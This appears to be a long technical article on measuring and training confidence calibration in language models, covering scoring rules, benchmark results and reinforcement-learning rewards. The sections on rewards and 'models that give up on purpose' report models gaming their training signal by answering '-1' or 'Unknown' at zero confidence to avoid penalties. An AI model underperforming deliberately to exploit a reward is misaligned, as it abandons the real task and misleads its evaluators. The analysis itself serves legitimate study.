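The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. It also ranks the expert ahead of the guesser when she states 99%, with 0.47 against his 0.56. But if she states 99.9%, her logarithmic score worsens to 0.69, which puts her behind the guesser, while her Brier score rises only to about 0.100.

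The Brier score is still a reasonable choice for ConfidenceBench because it is proper, but it measures knowledge as well as calibration. The last column of the table helps to separate the two. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but Opus improved on a constant confidence by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040, so Gemini matched Opus mainly because it knew more answers. The human volunteer improved by 0.103, more than either model.

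The same column shows that the five worst models differed in how useful their confidence was. All five scored worse than the random guesser, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues present as a sign of poor calibration. Claude Opus 4.1's confidence was still useful, because the model was right far more often than a guesser and its varying confidence scored better than a constant 67% would have. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence did no better than a constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's did much worse, and someone using it would have been better off ignoring its stated confidence and assuming 55% every time.

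### When a refusal counts as a guess

If a model refuses to answer, or its reply has no readable answer letter, ffrench-Constant and colleagues pick an option at random and record 25% confidence. Leaving such replies out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models refused most often, mainly on word lookups and mostly to avoid reproducing copyrighted text. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions. Anthropic's models almost never refused and stated low confidence instead.

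This treatment can reward a model for refusing to answer. A refusal scores 0.1875 on average, and lower scores are better. A model that answers and honestly states its confidence p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.1875 whenever p is between 25% and 75%. A model that is 50% sure would average 0.25 by answering honestly, so it would do better to refuse, even though its answer is twice as likely to be right as a random guess. The copyright refusals don't suggest that any model was exploiting this, but a developer tuning a model for the benchmark could. Asking again until the model gives a letter and a number would avoid the problem for models that eventually comply.

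### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, mostly with short written answers, that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. Models state a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the leading models had low accuracy and poor calibration. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives the first results as accuracy below 10% with calibration errors above 80 points.

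Its calibration error is a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight than the plain average does:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N)(cₖ − aₖ)² )

In late November 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard was right 54.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 39 points. The second-ranked model was right 46.5% of the time and had the lowest calibration error listed, 20 points. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives figures from May for some earlier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 46.4% of the time with an error of 51 points, GPT-5.4 Pro was right 44.3% of the time with an error of 38, and Claude Opus 4.7 was right 36.2% of the time with an error of 47.

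Calibration error on this test can fall as accuracy rises, even if models don't change how they state confidence. If a model always claims 100% confidence, its calibration error is the share of questions it gets wrong, which is 95 points at 5% accuracy and about 54 at 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error of 51 is close to 54, so much of its advantage over the first models may come from knowing more answers. The second-placed model has almost the same accuracy as Gemini but an error of only 20. This reflects a real difference in how it states confidence, because an error of 20 is possible only if its average stated confidence is below about 67%.

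Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error on ConfidenceBench was only 8.6 points. The two tests use different formulas, but that can't explain a gap this large. Newer models can also have low calibration errors on more ordinary work. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports median errors of about 7 points for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 when they labelled texts and gave their confidence. But good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six labs, found that models routinely gave confidences of 90–100% but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was in that range for almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5's varied more.

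Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam are high partly because of how the organizers chose the questions. They considered a written-answer question only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. If a tester keeps only those 100, the model's accuracy on them is zero and its calibration error is 90 points, even though it was perfectly calibrated on the original 1,000. The organizers didn't use later models to choose the questions, but those models are likely to share some of the older models' mistakes. The test is good evidence that models are overconfident on questions that earlier models got wrong, but much weaker evidence about their calibration on the questions people normally ask.

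Another reason is errors in the test itself. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 as they stood, corrected 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. If the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right one is marked wrong and looks overconfident. Eight models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on average on the checked version than on the original, and 30–40 points higher on questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. If an overconfident model's stated confidence stayed the same, a gain of 7–10 points in accuracy would narrow the gap between its confidence and its accuracy by the same amount. That is not negligible, but it is far less than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error of 51 points.

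### Changing the format or the wording

Giving a model answer options can greatly change its calibration error. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models the same questions twice, once as open-ended questions and once with the correct answer listed among three wrong ones. On OpenAI's SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 0.450 without the options to 0.037 with them.

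Most of that improvement came from getting more answers right. Adding options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35% to 73%, while the figures imply that its average confidence was roughly 80% without options and 70–77% with them. On the easier TriviaQA questions, adding options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 90% to 96% but made its calibration error slightly worse. These models are old now, but the results suggest that a low calibration error on a multiple-choice test such as ConfidenceBench may not carry over to open questions.

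The wording of the instructions matters less, at least for stated confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They left the questions unchanged and compared confidence only where the model gave an equivalent answer. The standard deviation of stated confidence across wordings averaged about 1 percentage point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 2 points on PopQA, a set of factual questions. For SAPLMA, a method that estimates confidence from a model's internal activity, it averaged 11 points on SciQ and 8 on PopQA. Rewriting the questions might cause larger shifts, but Xia and colleagues note that this is hard to do without changing the meaning.

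Stated confidence was steady partly because it changed little even between different answers. Xia and colleagues also drew ten answers to each question from the same model and compared its confidence in the most common answer with its confidence in the rarest. If a model answers "1879" most of the time and "1912" once, at most one can be the right year, so its confidence in them should usually differ. After subtracting the normal variation between equivalent answers, the average difference in stated confidence was only 3 points on SciQ and 7 on PopQA. On PopQA, stated confidence also had a calibration error of 61 points.

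Standard measures can miss this failure, as Xia and colleagues show with a simulation. They gave each question a difficulty drawn evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary estimator was given the difficulty but not the answer, and its confidence was the chance that an answer to that question would be right. It therefore gave every answer to the same question the same confidence, yet it got a calibration error of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an ROC area of 0.83. Its confidence would be enough for deciding which questions to pass to a human expert, but useless for choosing between two answers to one question.

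### When agreement looks like doubt

A tester can also estimate confidence without asking the model for a number. The tester puts the same question to the model many times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and uses each group's share of the total as the confidence in that answer. If the model gives the same answer 18 times out of 20, the confidence is 90%. This often works better than asking for a number, but it assumes that a model will keep repeating an answer it has learned.

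That assumption fails when a question has several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol. It correctly answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 replies, so its confidence is 0.9. When asked instead for an over-the-counter headache drug, it is again right 18 times, but 6 of those replies are "acetaminophen" and 12 are "ibuprofen". Its confidence in acetaminophen is then only 0.3, the same as if the other 14 replies had all been wrong.

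To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. They varied the number of correct answers while keeping the questions similar. For example, they could ask for someone who won a certain award between two years, then widen the range of years to include more winners. They tested 15 ways of estimating confidence. The table gives the averages for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

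| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Confidence from agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 92.3% |

Confidence measured by agreement among the model's answers is only 3 points above accuracy when a question has one correct answer, but 26 points below when it has six, because the model is right more often and its answers agree less often. Stated confidence barely changes and is far too high throughout. The gap between it and accuracy shrinks from 47 to 31 points, almost entirely because accuracy rises.

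The problem was worse for the larger Llama model. As the number of correct answers to a question rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter model but by only 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates between them.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues add up the probabilities of the different answers a model samples, so that acetaminophen and ibuprofen both count toward its confidence. This could also make a model look confident when it is undecided between two names and only one can be right. Wang and colleagues report that their method still works well on questions with one right answer, but their main measure, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't show whether the level of confidence is correct.

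### Points for claiming to be sure

An intuitive way to score stated confidence is to treat it as a bet on the answer. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) did this with four models and 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100. The model gained that many points if the answer was right and lost that many if it was wrong.

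If its chance of being right is p, its expected score is

px − (1 − p)x = x(2p − 1)

For any p above 50%, the factor 2p − 1 is positive, so the expected score rises until x reaches 100. A model that is 70% sure can expect 28 points from stating 70 and 40 points from stating 100. Below 50%, the best choice is the minimum of 1. The score is not proper because it rewards a model for stating one of the two extremes instead of its actual confidence.

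Saadat and Nemzer's results show that this is a practical problem. The last column of the table gives the score each model would have got if it had always stated a confidence of 100, calculated from its right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right answers out of 200 | Actual score | Score if it always claimed 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 13,795 | 13,800 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 8,543 | 6,600 |
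| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7,876 | 6,200 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | −1,785 | −5,400 |

Gemini 3 Pro got the top score, but it would have scored 5 points more by claiming certainty every time. Its score therefore doesn't support the conclusion Saadat and Nemzer draw from it, that the model generally gave higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The other three models gained from varying their confidence, but they rank lower because they got fewer answers right.

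A negative score doesn't prove overconfidence either, although Saadat and Nemzer interpret Llama 4 Scout's that way. The model was right 36.5% of the time. If it had stated a confidence of 36.5 for every answer, its average confidence would have matched its accuracy, but it would still have scored −1,971, lower than its actual score.

The same experiment shows that a good confidence score does little to predict how a model reacts to being challenged. In separate conversations, Saadat and Nemzer replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" GPT-5.2's number of right answers fell from 133 to 67 after "Are you sure?", and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 131 to 49 after "You are wrong!" Both models had clearly positive confidence scores. Someone who doubts an answer may therefore learn more by asking for a probability than by asking whether the model is sure.

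The flaw in the betting score is easy to locate. Write q for the stated confidence as a fraction and y for 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Divided by 100, the score for one answer is then

y − |q − y|

This score gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the absolute gap between confidence and outcome, the same penalty that rewards forecasters for exaggerating. Squaring the gap would remove that incentive while keeping the point for being right.

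## Adding a reward for correctness to a score for confidence

With the gap squared, the score for one answer becomes

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 70% confidence earns 0.91 and a wrong one loses 0.49. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this score to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

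### Why the likeliest answer, honestly rated, earns most

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q²

= 2pq − q²

= p² − (q − p)²

The subtracted term is zero when q = p, so honest reporting earns p² and any other report earns less. Since p² rises with p, the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it gives 1879 a 60% chance of being Einstein's birth year and 1880 a 30% chance, it can expect a score of 0.36 for answering 1879 and 0.09 for answering 1880.

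The Brier score alone does not favor answers that are more likely to be correct. Honest reports of 10% and 90% confidence get the same expected score, whereas their expected combined rewards are 0.01 and 0.81. Training on the Brier score alone can even push a model toward wrong answers, because the surest way to get a perfect score is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way after first training it for accuracy, it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was 0%.

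The reward for a correct answer has to be large enough to outweigh this temptation. If a correct answer earns one point and the Brier term has weight k, an answer with honestly reported confidence p has an expected score of p − kp(1 − p). This rises with p over the whole range only if k is at most 1, so the Brier term cannot have more weight than the reward.

The logarithmic score fails in the same role, although it is also strictly proper. With a point added for a right answer, an honest report expects

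p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.4, this is about −0.27. A model that is 40% sure therefore does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence, which earns 0. The same is true for any answer less than about 65% likely to be right. The table gives the expected reward for an honest report under four schemes.

| Reward | Certainly wrong | 10% likely to be right | 40% | 60% | 90% |
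|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier term alone | 0 | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + double Brier | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 0 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.57 |

A larger reward for correctness reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. As p approaches zero, the logarithmic penalty for a right answer at confidence p grows without limit, so some answers that are very unlikely to be right will always score lower than a deliberate error. A developer could cap the penalty by forbidding confidences very close to 0 or 1.

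The combined reward is also closely related to the error penalties in tests that let a model decline to answer. Suppose such a test has a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t. Adding up its scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, exactly half the combined reward. More generally, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a developer can give some thresholds more weight than others and the resulting reward will still never favour a dishonest confidence or a deliberate error.

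### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained one copy on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. In a third of the HotpotQA questions they removed one of the two paragraphs, and in another third they removed both, so the model often had to guess. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence from 0 to 1. For comparison, they trained other copies on correctness alone. The "Other tasks" figures in the table are averages over datasets that the model had not trained on.

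| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | ROC area | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
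| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | Correctness + Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the tasks used for training, the Brier term barely reduced accuracy and removed most of the calibration error. The model trained only on correctness never had to state a confidence during training, so its poor calibration could come partly from lack of practice at analysing its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave it the same instructions to do this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis, so the reward accounts for most of the gain.

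A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model was right, came close to the combined reward's calibration on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07. This fits the simpler explanation that any training on confidence would produce the HotpotQA result. But on other tasks the classifier was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an ROC area of 0.58 against 0.68 for the combined reward, and it requires running a second model.

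The averages for other tasks combine overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones. The HotpotQA-trained model was right 12% of the time on SimpleQA, with a calibration error of 0.34, and 91% of the time on CommonsenseQA, a set of easy multiple-choice questions, with an error of 0.30. Because these accuracies are so extreme, nearly all the SimpleQA error must be overconfidence and most of the CommonsenseQA error underconfidence. The figures imply an average confidence of roughly 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy differed by 79 points between the two sets but confidence by only about 15, so the model had learned to express doubt but not to adjust it to the difficulty of unfamiliar questions.

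If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in its different answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. For the model trained on both correctness and confidence, the total was close to 100% on HotpotQA. On other tasks the total often exceeded 100%, though by less than it did for the model trained on correctness alone.

### Models that give up on purpose

To test whether a model would exploit the logarithmic reward, Damani and colleagues built a guessing game. Five outcomes have fixed but hidden probabilities, and the model gets up to five past draws and has to predict the next one. With the Brier reward, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. With the logarithmic reward, it learned to answer −1, which isn't one of the outcomes, with zero confidence on nearly every question. The instructions had offered −1 as an alternative to predicting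 an outcome, which made this strategy easy to find. On HotpotQA, where the instructions gave no such hint, the model trained with the logarithmic reward reached 59.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.07. Both results were slightly worse than with the Brier reward, but the model showed no sign of avoiding the questions.

Tan and colleagues did find models giving up on ordinary datasets. They trained three small models with a range of rewards. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, on the hard questions in three datasets: two sets of mathematics problems and a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

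| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 42% | 21% |
| Correctness + Brier | 31% | 40% | 20% |
| Correctness + double Brier | 32% | 0% | 10% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Brier term alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Brier term alone wiped out accuracy on all three datasets. The double Brier and logarithmic rewards did the same on DeepMath but caused little or no damage on BigMath, so a developer who tested one of them only on BigMath might conclude that it was safe. On the altered HotpotQA questions, the double Brier term lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The proportionally larger drop on hard questions is what one would expect if the model was giving up on the questions it was least likely to get right. Some of its replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence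 of 0.

The theory doesn't guarantee good results either, because a proof that a behaviour earns the most reward doesn't show that training will find it. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores passes Tan and colleagues' test for removing the incentive to give up, but it still cut accuracy on the hard DeepMath questions from 42% to 29%.

### Later attempts to repeat the result

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models. For OLMo-2-7B, the calibration error was 0.09 with the combined reward, compared with 0.38 with correctness alone. The improvement was much smaller for Qwen3-8B, a newer model, with errors of 0.23 and 0.36. For both models, accuracy stayed within a point of that from correctness-only training.

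*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports less success in several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with a similar reward on TriviaQA. In the longest run, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 training steps, while accuracy moved between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning and conclude only that calibration was not easy to achieve.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model outputs. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many of their answers were wrong. A model that almost never outputs "30%" gets almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the combined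 reward on mathematics problems, its calibration error fell but its ROC area did not rise. Training had shifted its replies among a few high confidence values until their average about matched its accuracy. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier to a harder set of problems, while its average confidence dropped by 9.7%.

To fix this, they teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Then they train the model on equal numbers of examples at each target value. This improved both calibration and discrimination for the combined reward and for four related methods.

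A detail of the training procedure may matter as much. The usual algorithm subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same question from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains only right answers, half at 90% confidence and half at 95%. Their rewards are 0.99 and 0.9975, but after the division this small gap affects training as much as the gap between a right answer and a wrong one would. *EmoCaliber* (2025), which studies a model that identifies emotions in images, attributes severe overconfidence under Damani and colleagues' Brier term to this step. Removing the division and switching to a logarithmic reward fixed the problem, but the two changes were made together, so it is unclear which helped.

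Damani and colleagues left the division out, as did Tan and colleagues, whose models were mostly well calibrated under the combined reward. Wang and colleagues include it in their training formula. Some of the failures may therefore come from the algorithm rather than the reward, but nobody has yet compared training with and without the division while keeping the model, the data and everything else the same.

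Firmer evidence that the division does harm comes from a related case. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to follow a confidence threshold written in the prompt, something an earlier team had tried without success. They point out that if a group contains only two different rewards, the division erases the size of the gap between them, so a large error penalty has the same effect on training as a small one. Without the division, and with the rewards rescaled to keep training stable, their 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% that the higher threshold required.

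### Belief placed on wrong answers and on "I don't know"

The combined reward uses only the confidence in the answer given, so it ignores where the rest of the model's belief lies. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score for multiple-choice questions that takes this into account. He adds "I don't know" to the options and reads off the probability the model assigns to each. If c is the probability on the correct option, w the total on all the wrong ones and d the probability on "I don't know", the Distributional Correctness Score is

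DCS = (c − w) × (1 − d)

The score ranges from −1, for full belief in wrong options, to 1, for full belief in the correct one. Full belief in "I don't know" scores 0. A tester can multiply c and w by different weights to penalize errors more or less heavily.

In Burns's main example, the correct option is C. A model that puts 31% on A, 27% on B, 40% on C, 1% on D and 1% on "I don't know" scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. A second model that puts 40% on C, 21% on the wrong options and 39% on "I don't know" scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. The combined reward would be the same for both models if both answered C at 40% confidence.

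Because c, w and d add up to 1, the factor 1 − d equals c + w, and the formula simplifies to

DCS = c² − w²

So "I don't know" has no value of its own. Putting probability on it raises a model's score only by taking probability from wrong options, and lowers the score to the extent that it takes probability from the right one.

Burns states that the score is deliberately not proper, so a model can score better by misreporting its confidence. If a model is 70% sure of one option and 30% sure of another, reporting those probabilities gives it an expected score of 0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.16. Putting 100% on the likelier option gives it 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. When no option is more than 50% likely, the best report is 100% "I don't know". A model tuned to this score would end up making all-or-nothing reports, which would lose the distinctions the score was meant to capture and earn the same score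 as on a test with an error penalty of 1.

Burns defends the choice by arguing that each question has a fixed answer, so a model has no true frequency to report. But a tester can still measure calibration by collecting all the answers given at 70% confidence and counting how many are right. The better defence is that testers can use the score to describe models that nobody has tuned to it.

Burns applied the score to six small models on 12 benchmarks. On six of them, every model scored below zero. The best score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. He takes the negative scores as a sign of "significant tendencies towards hallucination".

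They are weaker evidence than that, because the score depends heavily on the number of options. A model that knows nothing and spreads its belief evenly over every option, including "I don't know", scores 0 with two ordinary options, −0.32 with four and −0.66 with ten, even though it isn't confident in anything false. The oldest and weakest model, DialoGPT-Medium, scored close to these values on several benchmarks: about 0 on PIQA (two options), −0.34 on MMLU (four) and −0.62 on MMLU Pro (up to ten). Comparing each model with the even-spread score for the same benchmark would be fairer, and by that standard most of the newer models' results on MMLU Pro, between −0.35 and −0.57, show some knowledge.

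### All wrong answers count alike

Neither score distinguishes among wrong answers. In one example, Damani and colleagues asked their model for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, for which the answer key had "Lithuanian-born French". The model replied "French" with 40% confidence. The grader required an exact match, so the reply counted as wrong and lost 0.16 points, the same as "American" would have lost at that confidence. Training on such marks also changes what the confidence means, because the model learns to predict whether its wording will match the key. For an answer like "French", a match can be much less likely than the answer being substantially right.

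The Distributional Correctness Score adds up the probabilities of all the wrong options, so probability placed on a nearly correct answer lowers the score as much as the same probability placed on an absurd one. For numerical questions, Burns suggests treating a range around the true value as correct. Small errors would then go unpenalized, but every value outside the range would still count as equally wrong.

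Tan and colleagues list partial credit as future work. Simply letting y take values between 0 and 1 in the combined reward would favour safe, partly right answers over risky exact ones. With q at 50%, an answer certain to get half marks would earn 0.5, while one with an even chance of full marks or none would earn only 0.25 on average, even though the expected mark is the same. The change would also make q a forecast of the mark instead of the probability of being right.

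## Correct answers at different levels of detail

Albert Einstein was born on 14 March 1879, but "March 1879", "1879", "the 1870s" and "the nineteenth century" are also correct answers to the question of when he was born. A scoring rule can give these less detailed answers partial credit without measuring how close a false answer is to the truth, because they are all true. The rule must still set the credit for each level of detail, which determines how confident a model should be in the exact day before giving it.

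### Ordered lists of correct answers

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers were 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so an ordinary test would mark all three wrong, although the model had apparently learned the year.

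To give credit for such knowledge, Yona and colleagues proposed GRANOLA QA (short for "granularity of labels"), which compares each reply with a list of correct answers, ordered from the most detailed to the least. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. Accuracy counts a reply as right if it matches anything on the list. Informativeness gives a reply that matches the i-th answer

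exp(−λ(i − 1))

points, where λ sets how quickly the credit falls. At λ = 0.5, the first answer earns 1 point, the second 0.61 and the third 0.37. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both earn 0.

Neither accuracy nor informativeness works well as a target on its own. A model can maximise accuracy by always giving the vaguest answer on the list. Informativeness removes that incentive, but it gives a model no reason to decline to answer, because it doesn't penalise wrong guesses.

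The test has 12,452 questions from an older set, EntityQuestions. Google's language model PaLM 2-L wrote the broader answers, using short descriptions from the database Wikidata. Yona and colleagues checked 124 questions by hand and found that all the added answers were true. In 6% of cases an answer was trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer, and in 9% the answers were not correctly ordered by level of detail.

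A harder problem is that the credit depends on an answer's position in the list, not on how much it narrows down the possibilities. The list for "Who is August von Hayek's child?" is "Friedrich Hayek" followed by "an economist", so "an economist" earns the same credit as "Essex" does for Fiona Lewis, even though "Essex" rules out far more possibilities. The same answer can also earn different credit in different questions. "England" is third in Fiona Lewis's list, but it would be second in a list that went straight from town to country.

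### Merging several replies into one

Yona and colleagues also proposed DRAG (decoding with response aggregation), a way to get better answers from an existing model. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. A language model then reads the replies and writes the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing useful in common. For example, DRAG combines the three replies about Mark Bils into "1958".

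When models answered in the usual way, marking their answers against the whole list instead of a single correct answer raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models rarely gave broad answers. With merged replies, the gain was nearly 20 points.

PaLM 2-M, the smaller of the two models tested, gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions when it answered normally. Telling it to say "I don't know" when unsure cut errors to 35–37%, as did merging its replies. With merging, the model declined fewer questions than with the instruction (about 7% against 20%) and gave more replies that were correct but less detailed (about 20% against 5%).

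Merging helped most with obscure subjects. Accuracy on exact answers fell steeply as subjects became less popular, measured by Wikipedia page views, while accuracy on the whole list levelled off. Yona and colleagues conclude that models know something about even very rare subjects, but in less detail. They acknowledge that some of this may be guesswork. A model that knows nothing about a particular person with a Russian-sounding name can still guess "Russia" as the birthplace and will often be right.

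### Points for the uncertainty an answer removes

In November 2026, Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, replaced list positions with a measure of how far an answer narrows down the possibilities. Write U₀ for the range of possibilities before the answer, U for the range left afterwards, and U* for the range left by the most detailed answer. A correct answer earns

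G = log(U₀ / U) / log(U₀ / U*)

For dates, the starting range is 1,000 years (365,000 days) and the smallest range is one day. A correct year narrows the range from 1,000 years to one, so it scores log 1,000 / log 365,000 = 0.539. A wrong answer scores −1 whatever its level of detail, and giving no answer scores 0.

The score therefore has an error penalty of 1, like AA-Omniscience's index. An answer with probability p of being right earns pG − (1 − p) on average, which is above zero when p is greater than 1/(1 + G). The last column of the table gives this threshold.

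| Correct answer | Range left | Points | Confidence needed to beat "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 day | 1.000 | 50% |
| Month | 1 month | 0.733 | 58% |
| Year | 1 year | 0.539 | 65% |
| Decade | 10 years | 0.360 | 74% |
| Century | 100 years | 0.180 | 85% |

A model needs more confidence to give a vaguer answer, because a vaguer answer earns fewer points when right and loses just as many when wrong. This seems reasonable for someone who would be embarrassed to get even the century wrong, but it also means that a model should not answer if it is 80% sure of the century and less sure of anything more specific.

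Places are scored the same way. The starting range is the 1,092 cities in Ellinger and Groh's dataset of famous people. A correct continent earns 0.181, a country 0.505, a region 0.796 and a city 1. These values are averages for each level, so "Monaco" would earn as much as "the United States", even though Monaco narrows down the city far more.

### When it pays to name the day

Suppose a model is certain that someone was born in 1879 and has a favourite day in mind, which has probability p of being right. "1879" earns 0.539 for sure. The full date earns 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, which averages 2p − 1. Naming the day is better when

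2p − 1 > 0.539

or p above about 77%. If the model isn't certain of the year, the same calculation applies to the chance that the day is right given that the year is. With a 90% chance of having the year right, it should name the day if that is more than about 69% likely to be correct, provided no other level of detail does better.

GRANOLA's informativeness score has no error penalty, so it sets a lower bar. The year comes third on the list, after the day and the month, and would earn the same 0.539 with λ at about 0.31. The day then pays when p is above 0.539. More generally, if a wrong answer loses k points, naming the day beats a certain year when

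p > (0.539 + k) / (1 + k)

which is 54% for k = 0 and 77% for k = 1.

The two rules can lead to different answers from the same beliefs. The next table shows the average points each answer would earn for a model that is 60% sure of the day but much surer of the year. Both columns use Ellinger and Groh's values for correct answers.

| Answer | Chance of being right | No error penalty | Error penalty of 1 |
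|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 60% | **0.60** | 0.20 |
| Month | 75% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Year | 95% | 0.51 | **0.46** |
| Decade | 99% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Century | 100% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should name the day, even though it will be wrong 40% of the time. A penalty of 1 makes the year the better answer, with a 5% chance of being wrong.

### Training a model to choose the level of detail

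Merging needs many replies to each question. Ellinger and Groh wanted models to choose a suitable level of detail in a single reply, and trained four open models to do so: LFM2.5-1.2B, Ministral 3 3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B. (The numbers give their sizes in billions of parameters.)

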